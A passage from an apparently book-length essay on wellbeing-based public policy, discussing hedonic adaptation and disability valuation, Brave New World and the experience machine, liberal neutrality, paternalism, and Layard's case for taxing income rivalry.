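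The lottery determined who was offered a house, but not which settlements got theirs first, so the evidence for fading depends on the early and late settlements being otherwise alike. They looked alike before building began. However, the fading was statistically significant only in Mexico, which had the largest sample. If the result holds more widely, a government would greatly overestimate the WELLBYs by surveying the families only once, at 16 months, and assuming that the gain would last. If it waited longer, it might conclude that dry floors are hardly worth paying for, even though the floors would still be just as dry.

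The economist Carol Graham has long worried about poor people who are content and people who are getting richer but are discontented. In a study of Peru, close to half of those whose incomes had risen the most said their economic situation had got worse. Afghans she surveyed in 2009 reported being happier than the world average, but they placed themselves below the average when asked to compare their lives with the best possible life. The second question gives people a higher standard, which may make it harder for low aspirations to hide deprivation.

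Adaptation is therefore a serious problem only for some policies. Relying on satisfaction scores will probably not lead a government to neglect unemployment or the kind of poverty found in Germany. It is much more likely to lead a government to undervalue better housing, the prevention of disability, and equal treatment for people who have never had it.

### The disability dilemma

Suppose a government wants to know how much to spend on preventing spinal injuries. On the British estimates, the lasting effect of a moderate disability is about a third of a point when the 1 to 7 scale is converted to 0 to 10. Over twenty years, that is a loss of 6.5 WELLBYs, compared with 13.6 if nobody adapted. Leaving aside lost earnings and medical bills, a government that can buy a WELLBY for £600, as in the invented parks programme, should pay no more than about £3,900 to spare someone twenty years of disability,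 which most people would find absurdly low.

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), an economist and a physician, show in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* that many patients would give up part of their remaining lives for better health. They asked people with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body) how much time they would give up to have normal bowels if they had ten years to live. The median answer was 18 months, although these patients' moods were similar to other people's. In an older study, many dialysis patients were willing to give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

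Most of the patients' adaptation seems to be real. Loewenstein and Ubel tested in several ways whether patients were as happy as they said. When they telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, they told half that the call came from their clinic and half that it came from university researchers interested in local residents. If patients were putting on a brave face for their doctors, those who thought the clinic was calling should have reported higher life satisfaction, but there was no difference. In another study, people reported their current mood whenever an electronic organizer beeped, at random times over a week, and dialysis patients' moods were only slightly worse than those of healthy people.

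Patients might also overestimate how much happier a cure would make them. This is hard to rule out, but a further experiment suggests that it isn't the only explanation. People who first thought about how their feelings had recovered from past events rated life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher. But they were still just as willing to give up years of life, or to risk death, to avoid either condition. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about what they can do and about the meaning of their lives, apart from how these affect their moods.

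Ignoring adaptation isn't a satisfactory solution either. A government could use healthy people's guesses about life with a disability, which are much gloomier than disabled people's own reports. But it would then be telling disabled people that their lives are worse than they say. This would be insulting, and it could also do practical harm, because the government may use the same estimates to decide how much saving a disabled person's life is worth.

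Suppose that a healthy person's life scores 7, a life with a certain disability scores s, and 0 is no better than not living. Then

value of preventing the disability, per year = 7 − s

value of saving a disabled person's life, per year = s

If a year with a disability scores 6.7, as adapted patients might report, and a healthy year scores 7, saving a disabled person's life counts for nearly as much as saving anyone else's, but preventing the disability adds only 0.3 points a year. If a year with a disability scores 4, as healthy people might guess, prevention adds 3 points a year, ten times as much, but a year of a disabled person's life counts for little more than half of a healthy person's. The value of a disabled person's year and the value of prevention always add up to 7, so raising one lowers the other.

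Asking patients what they would trade doesn't remove the problem. The colostomy patients' answers imply an s of about 6, while the dialysis patients' imply one below 3.5, which would make a year of a dialysis patient's life worth less than half of a healthy person's. Very few people who say they would give up years of life for a new kidney mean that doctors should save somebody else first. The natural conclusion is that losing the use of one's legs is worth preventing in its own right, but that saving a disabled person should not count for less. This policy is reasonable, but a government that only adds up scores can't adopt it.

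Life satisfaction might be a better measure than mood here, since Rosa can consider her lost abilities when she judges her life. But the British estimates show a good deal of adaptation in life satisfaction too.

For large public decisions, Loewenstein and Ubel propose that a random sample of citizens learn from experts how people in different conditions actually feel, and then decide together, rather than by formula, what else matters. This would correct healthy people's exaggerated fear of disability while still letting them consider abilities and freedom. However, most people in a random sample are not disabled, so people who have never lived with the condition would again have the most say, though including more disabled members would help.

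### Should a cheerful victim get less?

The same dilemma arises in court and in tax policy. Frey and Stutzer ask whether courts should award less to people who adapt well than to others who suffer the same physical harm in car accidents. They also ask whether the government should tax people who are content with little and exempt materialists, who suffer a great deal from losing income. They argue that maximizing happiness can't settle how to treat adaptation, and that a society has to decide this at a more basic level.

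Oswald and Powdthavee are more willing to let the size of an award depend on adaptation. In their model, a judge wants to give the victim back her earlier wellbeing. If y is her income before the accident, z is her income afterwards, v is the wellbeing that a given income brings and D is the remaining harm from the disability, the right compensation c solves

v(z + c) = v(y) + D

As she adapts, D shrinks, and so does c. If she used to earn £30,000, and one unit of log income goes with 0.4 points of wellbeing, as it does in international surveys, she would need a total income of about £164,000 a year before she adapts to a moderate disability. Afterwards she would need about £68,000. These amounts are only an illustration. Oswald and Powdthavee left compensation figures out of their final version because the effect of income is so hard to estimate.

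We can use the model to answer the question only if damages are meant to restore happiness. Courts also make a careless driver pay for what he took from someone, and Rosa's legs were worth the same whether or not she became cheerful again. If her cheerfulness reduced the award, the driver would pay less because of her effort to recover, and victims would have a reason to stay unhappy until the trial. Swedloff (2014), a legal scholar, warns that lawyers who use happiness data must first settle how the data relate to a fuller idea of wellbeing, and whether adaptation matters given the other aims of the law.

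### When to believe a contented answer

Defenders of satisfaction scores can reply to Sen that people in poor countries do report low satisfaction. In the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, Afghanistan came last, with an average of 1.4 out of 10 on the question about the best possible life. Whatever hid Afghans' deprivation in 2009 didn't hide it permanently. If resignation regularly cancelled out hardship, scores would not rise with income across the world. This is a strong reply to the claim that satisfaction scores don't reflect poverty, but a weaker one to the claim that they understate it. On the international estimate, someone with a sixtieth of another person's income scores only about 1.6 points lower. Income may matter that little, or the poorer person may have learned to settle for less, and the scores don't show which.

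Another reply is that policy should make use of the fact that people adapt. If people recover from some misfortunes by themselves but not from others, a limited budget does more good when it is spent on the others. Layard uses this argument to support spending on mental illness. It is convincing where people's feelings do recover, although the German evidence suggests that people adapt to poverty less than Layard assumes. Applying it to low aspirations would be perverse, because it would direct money away from people like Meena on the grounds that they had stopped asking for it.

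The philosopher L. W. Sumner tries to meet Sen's objection while still treating people as the authorities on their own welfare. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) he argues that a person is doing well if she is satisfied with her life and that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning more about her circumstances would not change it, given what she cares about. It is autonomous if her standards are her own and not the product of indoctrination or of a role that others trained her to accept. Sumner would accept people's judgements of their own lives unless there is reason to doubt that they meet these conditions. Rosa seems to meet both, but Meena may meet neither.

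Researchers could roughly test the effect of information by asking Meena how satisfied she is, telling her how women with similar incomes live elsewhere, and asking again later. If her score falls, her earlier satisfaction depended partly on not knowing how those women live. But no presentation of the facts is neutral. Loewenstein and Ubel report that patients make different choices depending on whether they hear about a treatment's risks or its benefits first. A vivid enough account of richer lives could probably make most people less satisfied, including people whose satisfaction was sensible.

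Autonomy is hard to test by asking people how much control they have over their lives, because someone who has learned to expect little may say she has plenty. Facts about a woman's circumstances are more useful, such as whether she went to school, how old she was when she married and whether the law allows her to leave the marriage. These facts give reason to doubt the answers of a whole group, but they don't show that any one woman's answer is wrong.

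Even with a reliable test, officials would not know what number should replace an answer that fails it. If they leave out the failed answers, the most oppressed people disappear from the total, and helping them adds no WELLBYs. If they replace Meena's 7 with a 4, they are maximizing their own judgment of her life. A more modest rule would treat low satisfaction as a reason to help, but never treat high satisfaction as a reason to refuse help to people who are hungry, sick or unfree. Under that rule, a health officer in Singur would have listened to the widowers' complaints and examined the widows anyway.

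## Engineered contentment, from Brave New World to mood-altering drugs

Nobody lowered Meena's expectations on purpose, but a government could deliberately make people content by changing how they feel about their lives instead of changing their lives.

Suppose a council can repair a damp flat for £10,000, which raises the tenant's life satisfaction by one point for ten years. That is 10 WELLBYs, at £1,000 each. A new pill costs £100 a year and makes her so cheerful that she stops minding the damp and rates her life two points higher. A WELLBY from the pill costs £50, so under the wellbeing-per-pound rule the council should buy pills. It would then have no reason to repair the flat unless the damp made her ill, because the repair would no longer raise her life satisfaction.

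One objection is that a government whose only goal is a mental state should choose the cheapest way of producing it, even if people's lives stay as bad as they were. Suppose a council could repair a tenant's flat or, for less money, supply a pill that made the tenant just as happy. Most people think the council would still have a reason to repair the flat. If they are right, the mental state can't be the only thing that matters. The argument doesn't depend on such a pill existing, because Layard claims that happiness is the overarching good, whatever drugs are available.

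### The Controller's case for soma

Aldous Huxley imagined a government of this kind in his novel *Brave New World* (1932). The World State grows its citizens in bottles and fits each caste for its work. When infants of the low Delta caste crawl towards books and flowers, nurses frighten them with sirens and electric shocks until they hate both. Children hear in their sleep, 150 times a night for twelve years, that everybody is happy now (Nettle, 2008). Adults who still feel low take soma, a drug that cheers them up without a hangover.

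Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, defends all this to John, a young man who grew up outside the system. Mond argues that people are healthy, safe and unafraid of death, and that they get what they want and never want what they can't have. He admits that the State gave up great art, religion and most of science to achieve this, but he thinks stability is worth the loss. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which the Controllers gave Cyprus to 22,000 members of the highest caste and let them run it. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. John answers by claiming the right to be unhappy.

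Mond's experiment is weak evidence, because the State had bred and trained all 22,000 participants for the best jobs, so naturally they fought over who should do the worst ones. His general position is harder to answer for anyone who thinks only happiness matters. Layard defends freedom on the grounds that people without it are miserable, but Mond's citizens lack freedom without being miserable.

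In Huxley's novel, the World State's methods also take away people's ability to object to them, a feature missing from the example of the pill. When John throws soma meant for a crowd of Deltas out of a window and tells them they are free, they attack him. The police spray soma into the air and play a soothing recording until everyone is embracing. Mond also suppresses a biology paper he admires because it might lead clever citizens to doubt that happiness is the highest good.

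A democratic government that wrongly believes people want more parks will probably hear complaints. The Controllers in *Brave New World* could be badly wrong about what is good for people and never find out, because their methods make people say they are content either way. This should worry even a utilitarian, who needs some way to tell when officials have made a mistake.

### The experience machine and its experiments

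Robert Nozick's experience machine raises the same problem without a dictatorship. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines scientists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside you don't know they are artificial. If only feelings mattered to us, we would have every reason to plug in. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that we also want to do things and not just seem to do them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with reality.

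According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long treated this thought experiment as a decisive argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. But if something else better explains why people refuse to enter the machine, their refusal is not evidence that reality matters.

Most people do refuse the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) put Nozick's original example to 79 people, and only 16 per cent said they would plug in. But about a third of those who refused ignored the terms of the example, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers were no better at keeping to the terms in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr. Of those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers had changed the example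 in a similar way, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

A more serious doubt concerns status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10 per cent swapped, though many must have received the one they liked less. People may similarly refuse the machine because it would take away the life they already have.

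Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked American undergraduates to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives chose reality. The figure was 13 per cent among those told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent among those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that 24 students answered each version, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student.

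Half of the students turned down Monaco, which they would not have done if people valued reality above everything else. But status quo bias can't easily explain all the results either. If it did, the proportion of students choosing to stay in the machine should have been close to the 84 per cent of Weijers's respondents who chose reality, and outside the prison version it was only about half. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the possible reasons for refusing.

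Weijers tried to remove status quo bias instead of reversing it. Clearing up irrelevant details in Nozick's example raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Asking what would be best for a stranger raised it by another 12, and supposing that the stranger had already spent half his life in machines added 12 more. About 55 per cent of the 82 people who read this last version chose the machine. Status quo bias therefore seems to explain between 12 and 24 points of the roughly 40-point rise, depending on whether choosing for a stranger counts as removing it. Nearly half still chose reality for the stranger, although he had enjoyed himself far more in the machine.

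People who chose the machine may also value reality, but not enough to give up so much pleasure for it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy severely criticizes the survey because respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But they also had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 thought it made no difference, so a third option would probably have changed little. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral concerns bias such comparisons, since a real life can help other people and a simulated one can't. Cosker-Rowland had asked respondents to ignore effects on others, though some may have been unable to.

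In a later survey by Weijers, 42 per cent of 140 American online workers thought it best for themselves to enter a machine. In a second group of 101, who imagined that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent thought so. People may prefer reality largely because the people they love are there, and that is not obviously a bias. Weijers also found that people who had often felt depressed in the past week were more willing to enter. He tested many characteristics, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, a government would find it easiest to persuade people who are already doing badly to accept artificial happiness.

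A mood-altering pill is a more realistic policy than an experience machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would enter the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that made them feel good without altering their view of the world, and 89 per cent would take one that improved their general functioning. Few people seem to object to pills as such. But when Kelly Inglis asked about a machine that would give everyone pure pleasure, with no simulated life, only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future to aim for.

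For these reasons, the experience machine is a much weaker refutation of hedonism than philosophers once thought. But a policy of maximizing good feelings is still open to objection, because it ignores whether people's experiences are real, and most people seem to care about that to some degree.

### What a better drug would change

Layard could reply that real drugs have side effects and wear off. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics described existing mood-brightening drugs as unsafe, not effective enough, short-lived and liable to side effects, but thought this was changing rapidly. More than twenty years later, nobody sells anything like soma, so the reply is still a good reason not to hand out pills. But it applies only to current drugs. If the £50 WELLBY became available, Layard would have to buy it or admit that something besides feeling good matters.

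Another reply is that contented people would neglect their future. A tenant who doesn't mind the damp may also ignore her cough, and a country of such people would soon have worse drains and fewer doctors. A government that counts future WELLBYs should count these losses, which might well outweigh the gain in cheerfulness. This is again a sensible warning about most drugs. But Huxley's citizens do a full day's work and take their soma afterwards. A drug that left people cheerful and diligent would avoid the losses, and a government that only adds up happiness would have no remaining reason to object to it.

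### Changing the judgement instead of the mood

Frijters and colleagues can give a better reply, because life satisfaction is a judgement, not a sensation. A tenant who feels wonderful can still see the mould on the wall, remember that she meant to become a nurse, and rate her life satisfaction at 4. This is partly right. The Swedish lottery prizes raised winners' satisfaction more than their happiness, so feelings and judgements don't simply move together. But recovery from depression also raises life satisfaction, and it would be surprising if a drug that greatly improved people's moods didn't affect their judgements.

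Governments can also change how people judge their lives without using drugs. The tenant rates her life by comparing what she believes about it with what she thinks a good life requires. Propaganda could persuade her that every flat in the country is damp, and a school could teach her from childhood that people like her shouldn't expect dry walls. Either would raise her score, just as repairing the flat would, even if nobody tampered with the survey.

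*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes an extreme version of this possibility, in which minor brain surgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. Unlike someone in Nozick's tank, she lives in the real world and can see it as it is. If a life goes well when the person's wants are satisfied, hers could hardly go better, yet she has no motive to change anything.

One response is that she should refuse the surgery because her new wants would not grow out of her present ones. The paper objects that this gives her a reason to refuse but doesn't show that her life would be worse afterward. This response also doesn't apply to a Delta, whose conditioning begins before he can form wants of his own. The paper proposes giving more weight to satisfied wants whose objects are more worth wanting. But like Nussbaum's test, this requires somebody else to decide what is worth wanting.

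Layard's plans for schools show how hard it is to draw the line in practice. In his lecture, he says that schools are the only way he can see to rebuild trust, since they hold children captive for 11 or 13 years. He wants to use them to influence young people's values, and in particular to make people care less about doing better than others. In his formula for utility, that means lowering *a*, the weight of other people's incomes. If everyone earns £30,000 and *a* is 0.7, each income counts for only £9,000. If schools could reduce *a* to 0.3, it would count for £21,000, although nobody would earn more. With *a* still at 0.7, everyone's income would have to rise to £70,000 to have the same effect.

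Most parents would probably be glad if their children grew up less envious. Layard also wants schools, parents and children to discuss the values openly, which Mond would never allow. But lessons that taught poor children not to mind being poor could raise measured happiness just as much.

### Telling treatment from pacification

A government should be able to pay for the treatment of depression without endorsing soma. Unlike a Delta, an ordinary patient asked for her treatment and knows what it is meant to do. The treatment doesn't depend on deceiving her, and it may correct false beliefs, since depression often convinces people that they are worthless. She can also stop taking the drug and decide whether she is better off without it.

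Consent, accurate beliefs and the freedom to stop are therefore reasonable tests, but each needs care. A Delta would eagerly agree to take soma, but consent means little if the government has trained someone from birth to give it. Sumner's condition that satisfaction be autonomous also rules out this kind of conditioning. People in the experience machine may have agreed to enter it, but they are wrong about nearly everything that happens to them afterwards.

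Patients can be free to stop a drug even if stopping is hard, as it is for some people whom antidepressants have helped. The greater danger is a drug that removes the wish to stop. Doctors could check for this by pausing the treatment, where that is safe, and asking the patient whether she wants to resume it. Nozick's original experience machine allows something similar, since its users come out every two years to choose again, but in his 1989 version they enter for life.

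A government that only adds up WELLBYs can use these tests as rules of thumb, but it has to drop them whenever deception or compulsion would produce a higher total.

The tests also don't settle what the council owes the tenant. Suppose it offers her the pill but refuses to repair her damp flat. She understands exactly what the pill does, accepts it, and can stop whenever she likes, so she passes every test. But she could only choose between living in the damp flat with the pill and living there without it. The council would learn more by letting her choose between the pill and the repair. If she chose the repair, knowing that the pill would raise her score more, that would be good evidence that she wants something her score doesn't measure.

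## Liberal neutrality, paternalism and individual rights

Suppose the tenant chooses the repair and the council puts the pill in her water anyway. She can complain that the council has no business deciding that a satisfied life is the best kind, and also that it overrode her choice for her own good. If the council instead evicts her because her neighbours dislike her and their combined relief exceeds her distress, she has a different complaint, that the council wronged her for the sake of a larger total.

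These complaints appeal to liberal neutrality, the case against paternalism and individual rights. A policy can justify one of them without the others. A subsidy for opera favours one view of how to live but forces nobody to listen. A seat belt law is paternalistic but neutral, since drivers of every creed want to survive. The eviction raises only the complaint about rights, because nobody claims that it is good for the tenant or that her way of life is worse than her neighbours'.

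### Whether the state may prefer satisfied lives

The best-known modern argument for neutrality comes from Rawls. People who think freely and reason in good faith still reach very different views about religion and how to live, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Yet they all have to obey the same laws. A government that respects them as equals should therefore justify what it does with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. The claim that life satisfaction is the highest good is not such a reason, because a devout Catholic or an ambitious scientist can reasonably reject it.

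Tahzib (2019) points out in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* that the two sides often mean different things by neutrality. Neutrality of consequences would forbid the state to make any way of life more successful than another. Almost everyone rejects this as impossible, since any law helps some ways of life more than others. Neutrality of justification forbids only certain reasons for state action, such as the claim that people would lead better lives without their religion. Under this second kind, the state may build a hospital even though a sect that rejects medicine gains nothing from it, but it may not close the sect's chapel because it thinks the members would live better without it.

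On the second reading, neutrality rules out few of the policies that happiness researchers recommend. A neutralist could support government-funded therapy because depression stops people from doing whatever they want to do, but she couldn't support ranking every policy by life satisfaction on the grounds that satisfaction is what ultimately matters. A defender of this ranking might say that total satisfaction is a convenient summary of many things people want, but then he can't explain why it should prevail when citizens want something it leaves out.

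Advocates of happiness policy can reply that governments already pursue goals that aren't neutral, such as GDP growth. Suppose Ruth gives up a well-paid job to look after her mother, who has dementia. GDP falls by what she used to produce and doesn't count her care, though it would count the same care from a paid nurse. Satisfying people's preferences, the usual goal in welfare economics, also depends on the disputed theory that people are better off when they get what they want. If economists measure preferences by what people will pay, the preferences of the rich count for more.

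This is a good answer to anyone who thinks economic growth is a neutral goal. But in *… and the Pursuit of Happiness*, the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, calls the idea that governments maximize GDP a "straw man", because governments have always had many objectives. A neutral government can also want its citizens to have more money because, as Rawls argued, money helps with almost any plan of life. Ruth, for example, could spend it on a night nurse. It's less obvious that an extra point of satisfaction helps with every plan.

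Frijters and colleagues have a better reply. They argue that life satisfaction imposes no view of the good life because people rate their lives by their own standards. Ruth's case is difficult for this argument. She answers 4 because she is exhausted and misses her friends, but she believes that a daughter owes her mother this care and would make the same choice again. If a government campaign persuades her to put her mother in a home and her score rises to 6, the rule counts a gain of 2 WELLBYs a year, even though she has failed her mother by her own standard. Her answers are accurate, but they measure how satisfied she is, not whether she is living as she thinks she should.

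Someone who puts duty first might count duty in her rating and answer 8. Some people surely do this, but others answer the question literally, and we can't tell from the number which they did. The ONS question about whether the things people do are worthwhile would probably capture Ruth's view better, but WELLBYs don't include it.

Letting people rate their lives by their own standards may make the measurement neutral, but it doesn't make raising the score a neutral goal, because some people have religious or professional standards that give them reason not to seek a high score. A nun may regard satisfaction with herself as a form of pride. A mathematician may think that she would do worse work if she were ever satisfied with it.

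*Be happy* (Fabian and Pykett, 2021) adds that respondents choose only the number. Researchers then choose the variables that might explain it, and nobody asks Ruth why she answered 4. If their list includes hours of unpaid care but not religious duty, her answer becomes evidence that caring for a parent is bad for people. Fabian and Pykett suggest that governments hold a public debate on any proposal based on satisfaction data before adopting it. Ruth could then give her reasons, but they would matter only if the debate could overrule the data, in which case maximizing the total would no longer be the government's only goal.

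Layard could instead reject neutrality, as Tahzib himself does. Tahzib defends perfectionism, the view that the state must promote good lives. But this view would not help Layard much, because perfectionists want the state to encourage worthwhile ways of life and discourage worthless ones. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, hold by contrast that the ultimate test of a society is how happy people are, however they became so. They think John Stuart Mill was confused to rank poetry above pushpin (a simple children's game) for any reason except its effects on happiness. A perfectionist might subsidize poetry even if pushpin produced more WELLBYs, so both defenders of neutrality and perfectionists can object to maximizing satisfaction.

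### Wellbeing as citizens conceive it

In 2015 the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius proposed that governments should promote wellbeing as citizens themselves conceive it, a view they call pragmatic subjectivism. They argue that a policy meant to benefit people should make sense from those people's point of view. They accept that people can be wrong about what is good for them, but argue that officials have no better access to the truth.

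On this view, officials should look to what a person values for her own life, which Haybron and Tiberius call her personal welfare values. These are more stable than preferences and don't include everything she values. Ruth, for example, may also care about rainforests she will never see. An official who asked Ruth what she wanted from her life might learn that a nurse two nights a week would suit her much better than a place for her mother in a home, even if the place would raise Ruth's score more. O'Donnell and Oswald's proposal to let citizens weight the four ONS questions is a narrower version of the same idea.

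The main difficulty is separating the values that concern a person's own welfare from their other values. Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that nobody can do this without a theory of wellbeing, which Haybron and Tiberius hoped to avoid relying on. Ruth, for example, may not know whether caring for her mother is part of her welfare or something she sacrifices her welfare for. Haybron and Tiberius could limit themselves to clear cases such as health and freedom from suffering, but Hersch replies that every major theory already agrees on those, so officials wouldn't need pragmatic subjectivism to decide what to do.

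Hersch also asks how Haybron and Tiberius can be confident that people's values are mostly right without some standard to check them against. This objection is weaker, because if a government follows citizens' values out of respect for the citizens, it doesn't need to know how often those values are right. A doctor can likewise respect a patient's refusal of surgery without thinking the refusal wise.

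As a compromise, Hersch takes one central requirement from each of the main families of theories. For the purposes of policy, something counts towards a person's wellbeing only if it really happens and she both experiences and endorses it. This rules out the experience machine, and it counts Ruth's care for her mother if she endorses that life. The compromise still favours some views of wellbeing over others. Hersch accepts that if a scientist's work leads to a cure she never hears about, the cure does nothing for her wellbeing. Someone who values achievement above all may think the cure is what would make the scientist's life a success.

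*Well-Being as a Primary Good* (Wren-Lewis 2013) starts instead from the question of what the state may legitimately do. In Rawls's theory, primary goods, such as liberty and income, are things people need whatever they want from life. According to Hersch, Wren-Lewis argues that psychological wellbeing is another primary good. A severely depressed person can't do much for her mother, her church or her career, so the state may help her recover without deciding which of these should matter to her.

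Hersch objects that this covers only the psychological part of wellbeing and treats it only as a means. Those limits are an advantage in a theory of what the state may do, though they would be a serious defect in a theory of wellbeing. The argument supports treating people who answer 4 because they are too depressed to get out of bed. It gives very little reason to move contented park users from 7 to 8, since they can already pursue their aims. Officials would still have to decide how much psychological wellbeing is enough, and satisfaction might be a poor guide, since Ruth also answers 4 but is perfectly able to do what she thinks matters most.

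### Taxing the race for income

Layard's case for taxing the race for income is a good test of what counts as paternalism because it contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. He argues that people harm each other by trying to get ahead, and that they also harm themselves by failing to foresee that they will get used to having more money.

Take the harm to others first. Suppose that n identical people each earn £1 an hour, and that each compares her income with the average. If Anna works one more hour, she gains a pound, which is worth m to her, and loses an hour of rest, which is worth c. Without a tax, she keeps working until

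m = c

But her extra pound raises the average income by 1/n. That costs each of the n people a/n of the value of a pound, where *a* is the weight they put on average income. Together they lose *a* times the value of a pound. Counting everyone, Anna should stop working when

m − n × (a/n) × m = c, or m(1 − a) = c

If the government taxes income at a rate t and returns the revenue in equal shares, she keeps only 1 − t of each pound and works until

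m(1 − t) = c

The two conditions match when t = a. Layard gets the same result by asking how hard people would agree to work if they decided together, since a pound that everyone gains is worth only 1 − a to each person.

Suppose an hour's work pays Anna £10, she values an hour of rest at £6, and *a* is 0.7. If she works, she gains £4 but others lose £7 between them, so everyone together is £3 worse off. With a 70 per cent tax she would keep only £3 of her pay, which is less than the £6 she values the rest at, so she would choose not to work.

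Layard concludes that taxes should be higher than they would be if people didn't compare incomes, not that they should be higher than they are now. Economists normally count it as a cost when taxes discourage work. Layard argues that there is no such cost until the tax rate passes *a*, because the work discouraged up to that point did more harm than good. His argument also assumes that people don't compare their leisure in the same way. If Anna's neighbours envied her holidays as much as her pay, the tax would just lead people to compete over leisure instead of income. Layard says there is some evidence that people don't compare leisure in this way.

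The harm to oneself has a similar formula. Suppose that people judge this year's income partly against last year's, so that what matters to Anna is y − b × (last year's y). A pound this year then takes away b of the value of a pound next year. If she doesn't foresee this, the corrective tax is

t = b(1 − d)

where d is the yearly rate at which she discounts later satisfaction. With b at 0.5 and d at 1.5 per cent, the tax is about 49 per cent. If she does foresee it, she has already taken it into account when deciding how hard to work, and there is nothing for the tax to correct.

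Only the second tax, on habituation, is paternalistic. Mill's harm principle allows the state to restrain people to prevent harm to others, and if Anna's extra hour makes Ben worse off, taxing it is like taxing smoke from her chimney. The habituation tax protects only Anna, from a mistake about her own future. An article from ISI, a conservative American educational organisation, argues that economists disguise paternalism by describing it as a remedy for harm to others. That criticism applies to the habituation tax if anyone defends it as such a remedy, but it does not apply to the tax on rivalry.

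Layard defends taxing income because people don't foresee that they will get used to having more of it, and he compares this to smoking and other addictions that governments already tax. Many smokers want to stop, however, and in 2005 Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that people likely to smoke reported being happier where cigarette taxes were higher. By contrast, few people ask the government to help them earn less. Some people might also know that they will get used to a bigger income and still want it, for their children's sake or because they love their work. The government could test whether people are making a mistake by telling them what researchers know about habituation. If they kept working just as hard, the government would have little reason to think that they just hadn't foreseen getting used to the money.

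The evidence for this part of the tax has also weakened. In 2006 Layard cited American data in which changes in income affected happiness more than the level of income did, which implies that b is above 0.5. In their 2023 textbook, he and De Neve say there is little evidence that people adapt to income once researchers account for comparisons with other people. The Swedish lottery winners' satisfaction didn't fade either. If b is close to zero, the paternalistic tax is too, and only the tax on rivalry is left.

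### Helping people who would choose otherwise

A government can be paternalistic without taxing or forbidding anything. In the 2000s the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Their position, libertarian paternalism, is that governments may steer people as long as they leave every option open and steer them towards what they would choose if they thought calmly about it.

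Fabian and Pykett ask whether happiness policies meet the same standard, and conclude that most do not. A nudge is supposed to lead Anna to her own goal, but a policy that aims at a happy state of mind leads her to happiness whether or not that is her goal. In the 2012 survey by Benjamin and his colleagues, people's choices matched what they expected to make them happier in 83 per cent of cases on average, but in fewer than half on some questions.

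Layard and De Neve answer the "nanny state" charge by saying that freedom is very important to wellbeing, so a government that pursues wellbeing will restrain itself and offer opportunities that people can use or not. This is a fair reply for most of their recommendations, such as therapy, which people can decline. But if compulsory exercise classes raised satisfaction by 0.2 points and the loss of freedom lowered it by 0.1, a government that maximized satisfaction would have no reason to make them optional.

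Fabian and Pykett prefer "boosts", which teach people skills they can use for their own ends. They set three conditions. A boost should give people a lasting ability, it should not treat them as defective, and they should take part knowingly and willingly. A British scheme that made unemployment benefits conditional on attending positive psychology sessions fails the second condition because it treats claimants' attitudes as the cause of their unemployment, and the third because they can't afford to refuse. Healthy Minds, a course in British schools that teaches pupils to manage their emotions, does better, provided every pupil takes it and not just the difficult ones.

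School lessons are a poor example of willing participation because they are compulsory. Fabian and Pykett are right that paternalism is generally less of a problem in education, but schools are also where Layard hopes to change what people value. A lesson that teaches pupils to calm down before an exam gives them a skill they can ignore later, but if it also teaches them not to care about exams, as it easily could, it chooses part of their conception of a good life for them.

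### Should envy count?

The tax on rivalry is not paternalistic, but it gives weight to a feeling that many people think the state should ignore. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued that the social total should leave out antisocial feelings such as envy, malice and sadism. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards Ben doesn't require anyone to help him resent Anna. The libertarian writer Will Wilkinson has objected to Layard's tax on the similar grounds that the problem may be with Ben if he feels worse because Anna got a raise.

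Layard replies that libertarians who won't pander to envy apparently don't mind pandering to greed. He would like education to reduce both, but he thinks that policy should meanwhile suit the state of mind that people actually have. The remark about greed is unfair as it stands, since wanting more for yourself is not the same as wanting others to have less. It can be turned into a much better argument by rewriting Layard's formula for what matters to Anna:

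y − aȳ = (1 − a)y + a(y − ȳ)

The first part on the right is the value she gets from her income itself, and the second is the value of being ahead of the average. If *a* is 0.7, 30p of the value of an extra pound comes from what it buys and 70p from getting ahead. If the state ignores Ben's pain at falling behind, it should also ignore Anna's pleasure in outranking him, because both depend on the other person having less. The extra pound is then worth only 30p to society, and the right tax is still 70 per cent. The right tax falls to zero only if the state counts Anna's pride but not Ben's envy, and it's hard to see why it should treat them differently.

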